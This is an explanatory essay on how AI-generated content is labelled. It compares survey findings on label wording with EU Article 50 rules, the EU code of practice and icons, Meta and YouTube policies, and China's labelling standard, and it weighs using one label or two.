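A label has to describe the content accurately, in terms that viewers understand, even if the choice of words changes belief only a little. Wittenberg and colleagues drew on the five-country survey for their advice on wording in the 2023 brief. Platforms and legislatures should choose a label's wording to fit its purpose. A label meant to tell people how content was made should probably mention AI, while words such as "manipulated" are better suited to misleading content.

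A label's purpose also affects its tone and what a platform does with the post. A process-based label would probably need neutral wording, because much of the content it covers is harmless. A label on misleading content can sound negative, since its aim is to reduce belief and engagement. For the same reason, Wittenberg and colleagues thought that platforms should not demote posts in people's feeds for carrying a process-based label, but should perhaps demote AI content labeled false or misleading. They also wanted labels to make clear what they don't cover, account for differences between languages, and look consistent across settings, because too many types of label would confuse people.

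### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has since made some AI labels compulsory. Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. The duty to label is narrower than the headline of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) suggests, and the Act doesn't prescribe "AI-generated" or any other wording.

Providers, the companies that develop generative AI systems, must put a machine-readable mark in what their systems produce. Deployers, the people and organizations that use AI professionally, must visibly label deep fakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A person who posts a deep fake purely for fun does not have to label it.

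The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It delayed only one of the Article 50 duties described here, the requirement to add machine-readable marks. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to add them, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The duty to label deep fakes kept its original date, but it doesn't apply to images, audio or video generated before then. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

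The legal text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, requires deployers to disclose that a deep fake "has been artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission (2026) explained in its final guidelines of July 20 that generating content means creating new material with AI, and manipulating it means altering existing material with AI. Both words therefore describe a process. Survey respondents, however, took "manipulated" on its own to mean misleading, so an organization that copied the word onto a label would be warning readers that the content is misleading, perhaps without intending to. "AI manipulated" would be closer to the legal meaning, because respondents took that phrase to describe a process.

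The legal and public meanings of "deep fake" are closer. The Act applies the term to AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Survey respondents also associated the term with misleading content, but they applied it to deceptive content made without AI, which the Act leaves out. The spliced video in the brief would need no label under Article 50 if its maker had used ordinary editing software.

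The legal term also covers some content many viewers would not call deceptive. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the past year's results. The message may be sincere, but the executive never recorded it. Content can qualify even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone, and even if the person shown does not exist, as long as such a person plausibly could. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or a video of mice arguing about cheese is not a deep fake. Removing a passerby from the background is usually too minor to count, so the brief's family photo would probably need no label even if a professional had edited it.

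Under the Act, whether content needs a label thus depends largely on its capacity to mislead, but the label discloses only the use of AI. According to the code of practice that accompanies Article 50, the disclosure is not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy. A viewer who knows the rule could still reasonably treat the label as a warning. Viewers unfamiliar with the rule might assume that an unlabeled picture was made without AI, when it could be a fantasy image that the Act exempts or something a private user made.

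### The wording of the EU label

Independent experts drafted the code, which the European Commission published on June 10, 2026. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Organizations that choose another method have to show that it satisfies the law.

The only text the code requires on a visual label is the acronym "AI", in capital letters. The English acronym is normally required even in countries where people say "IA" or "KI", unless national language law rules it out. The code encourages organizations to add whether AI generated or modified the content, and which part it changed. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* offers three free designs: a plain "AI" icon, one for fully generated content and one for content that AI has partly modified.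 One suggested use of the third icon is for a real photograph of an empty apartment to which AI has added furniture.

The move to "modified" fits the survey's findings. A draft of the code, described in Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content*, had a category for "AI-assisted or AI-manipulated" content. "AI modified" sounds less like wrongdoing, although the survey did not test it. The closest term tested was "edited", which respondents did not closely associate with either AI or misleading content. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" shifted its meaning toward process, and it would probably do the same for "modified".

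The survey did not test "AI" on its own either. The Commission tested the icons with users in several member states, and they performed better with a word such as "modified" than without one, so it is odd that the word is optional. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* reports a possible reason from the law firm Bird & Bird. "Generated" can imply that a work has no human author, which might weaken a copyright claim, so requiring people to choose between "generated" and "modified" could have legal consequences for whoever applies the label.

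Leaving the word out gives viewers less information about what AI did. Altay and Gilardi found that people who saw "AI-generated" on a headline seemed to assume that AI had done everything. A plain "AI" label is even less informative on an apartment photo in which the rooms are real and the furniture is not. The Commission's tests are useful here because the five-country survey included no EU country and only three of the EU's 24 official languages (English, Spanish and Portuguese).

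### Meta's "AI info" and YouTube's "altered or synthetic"

Meta's label had a different problem. It was easy to understand but often seemed wrong. In April 2024 the company announced that it would label images, video and audio "Made with AI" when users said they had used AI or when Meta detected industry-standard signals of AI in the file. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Some editing tools added the same signals after a small AI edit that image generators added to entirely AI-generated pictures.

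In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. That September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, and kept it in view for content that AI had generated.

"Made with AI" closely resembles "AI generated" and "generated with an AI tool", which survey respondents readily associated with AI content. The complaints were about which images Meta labeled, and a comprehension survey could not have predicted them. "AI info" avoids the problem because it doesn't mean that AI made the picture, so it is not false on a retouched photograph. But viewers who keep scrolling don't learn from it what AI did. Meta later moved the label into a menu, which bothered photographers less but also made viewers much less likely to see it.

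Meta also planned a more prominent label for content digitally created or altered, with or without AI, that carried a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Two months before the April announcement, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, had criticized the company's focus on AI in a case about a misleading video of President Biden that was edited without AI. Meta was therefore combining a process-based label with something close to a harm-based one, much as the brief had suggested.

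In March 2024 YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic content that was "altered or synthetic", a term that does not mention AI but includes content made with generative AI. The label normally appeared in a video's expanded description, and more prominently on the video itself for sensitive topics such as elections and health. Creators did not have to disclose beauty filters or obviously unrealistic animation.

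This wording is weak, judging by the survey. Respondents did not closely associate "synthetic" with AI content or with misleading content, and the same was true of "edited", the tested term closest to "altered". Combining two vague words may not make either clearer. YouTube did add a short explanation that sound or visuals had been significantly edited or digitally generated, which probably helped anyone who read it. The broad wording also has an advantage over "AI-generated", because it is still accurate for a realistic video altered by hand. YouTube followed the brief's advice on ranking more closely, telling creators that disclosure would not limit a video's audience or its ability to earn money.

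### China's two-part label

China's labeling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. Under the accompanying national standard, a visible text label must contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, *rengong zhineng*. It must also contain *shengcheng* ("generated"), *hecheng* ("synthesized") or both.

The first part avoids the survey's clearest translation problem, because respondents in China read "artificial" as "made by a human" only when the word stood alone. *Hecheng* is less certain because it is close in meaning to "synthetic". Pairing it with "AI" should help if this works as it did for "manipulated", but the survey did not test that combination.

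Chinese platforms must also vary the label according to their evidence. If a file's metadata shows that AI generated it, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If the only evidence is the user's declaration, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only detected signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This is more honest than presenting a detector's estimate as a fact, but viewers have to notice a fine distinction in a small label. The survey tested plain terms without these qualifications, so it doesn't show whether viewers would notice.

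The platforms' duty applies to AI content whether or not it misleads anyone, so digital art and a fabricated news video can receive the same label. Of the rules and policies compared here, this comes closest to a purely process-based system, and its wording matches that purpose.

### Questions that the survey cannot settle

The survey gives good reasons to prefer some words over others, but it cannot determine how much AI use should trigger a label. Meta came to distinguish between generated and edited content. YouTube asked whether content was realistic, and the EU asks whether an edit affects how authentic or truthful the content seems. Even if a platform knows that people would apply "AI generated" to a retouched photograph, it can't infer from this whether they need to know about the retouching.

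The survey also can't show who should apply the label. The EU requires professional users to do it, YouTube required creators to, and China divides the duty among AI services, platforms and users. Someone who uploads a video usually knows how it was made but may have a reason to lie about it, while a platform has less reason to lie but often doesn't know. AI companies could make honest disclosure easier by letting users add a visible label as they create the content, which the EU code encourages, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

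Whether labels should be compulsory is also a separate question. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argued that Europeans have a right to know whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calls compulsory labels, particularly watermarks, neither reasonable nor effective. It recommends building trust in all digital content without singling out AI. Experiments can test the claim about effectiveness, but they have less bearing on a right to know, which could justify a label even if it changed nobody's beliefs.

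### One label or two

A single AI label used everywhere would be easy to teach and recognize. A regulator could enforce it by asking whether someone had used AI, without ruling on whether a political video was true. That is a serious advantage because governments have an interest in the outcome of such rulings. Platforms have also become less willing to judge what is true. Meta ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users. A single label would also avoid having too many label types, which the brief warns about, and a practical problem raised by Bird & Bird, according to PPC Land. If several agencies work for one advertiser and each designs its own compliant label, the advertiser's content could carry many different marks.

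But a uniform label avoids judgments about deception only if it goes on everything made with AI. It would then appear on harmless art and accurate posts, and the experiments suggest people would trust these less as a result. It also would not cover cheapfakes, which are made without AI. If lawmakers exempt harmless content, someone again has to judge what is deceptive. Under the EU guidelines, a deployer deciding whether something is a deep fake has to consider its context and likely audience, including any children or older people who may be easier to mislead. This is easier than judging every claim in a post, since there is usually a record of whether a politician gave a speech, but much harder than checking a file for signs of AI.

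The argument for separate labels is that viewers need different information about different posts. Someone looking at an AI illustration of a real flood needs to know that the flood happened but the picture is not a photograph. Someone watching a spliced speech needs to know that the footage is real but gives a false impression. An "AI" label cannot fully convey either message. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* similarly argues that labels should signal whether changes matter to audiences, and not only describe them technically. With two labels, a platform could also demote misleading posts without penalizing everyone who uses AI. Different people could apply each label, so a dispute over whether a post is misleading would not have to delay labeling it as AI-made.

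Judging whether a post misleads takes time, however, and most posts will never be reviewed. Earlier research cited in the brief found that fact-checking warnings made posts without them seem more credible, even when those posts were false. Viewers might therefore assume that a post with an "AI" label but no warning had been checked and cleared. They may also keep treating the process-based "AI" label as a warning, which would blur the distinction between the two labels. They would be just as likely to misread a single "AI" label this way, because the wording would be the same. The second label adds the work of deciding what misleads and the arguments over who gets to decide.
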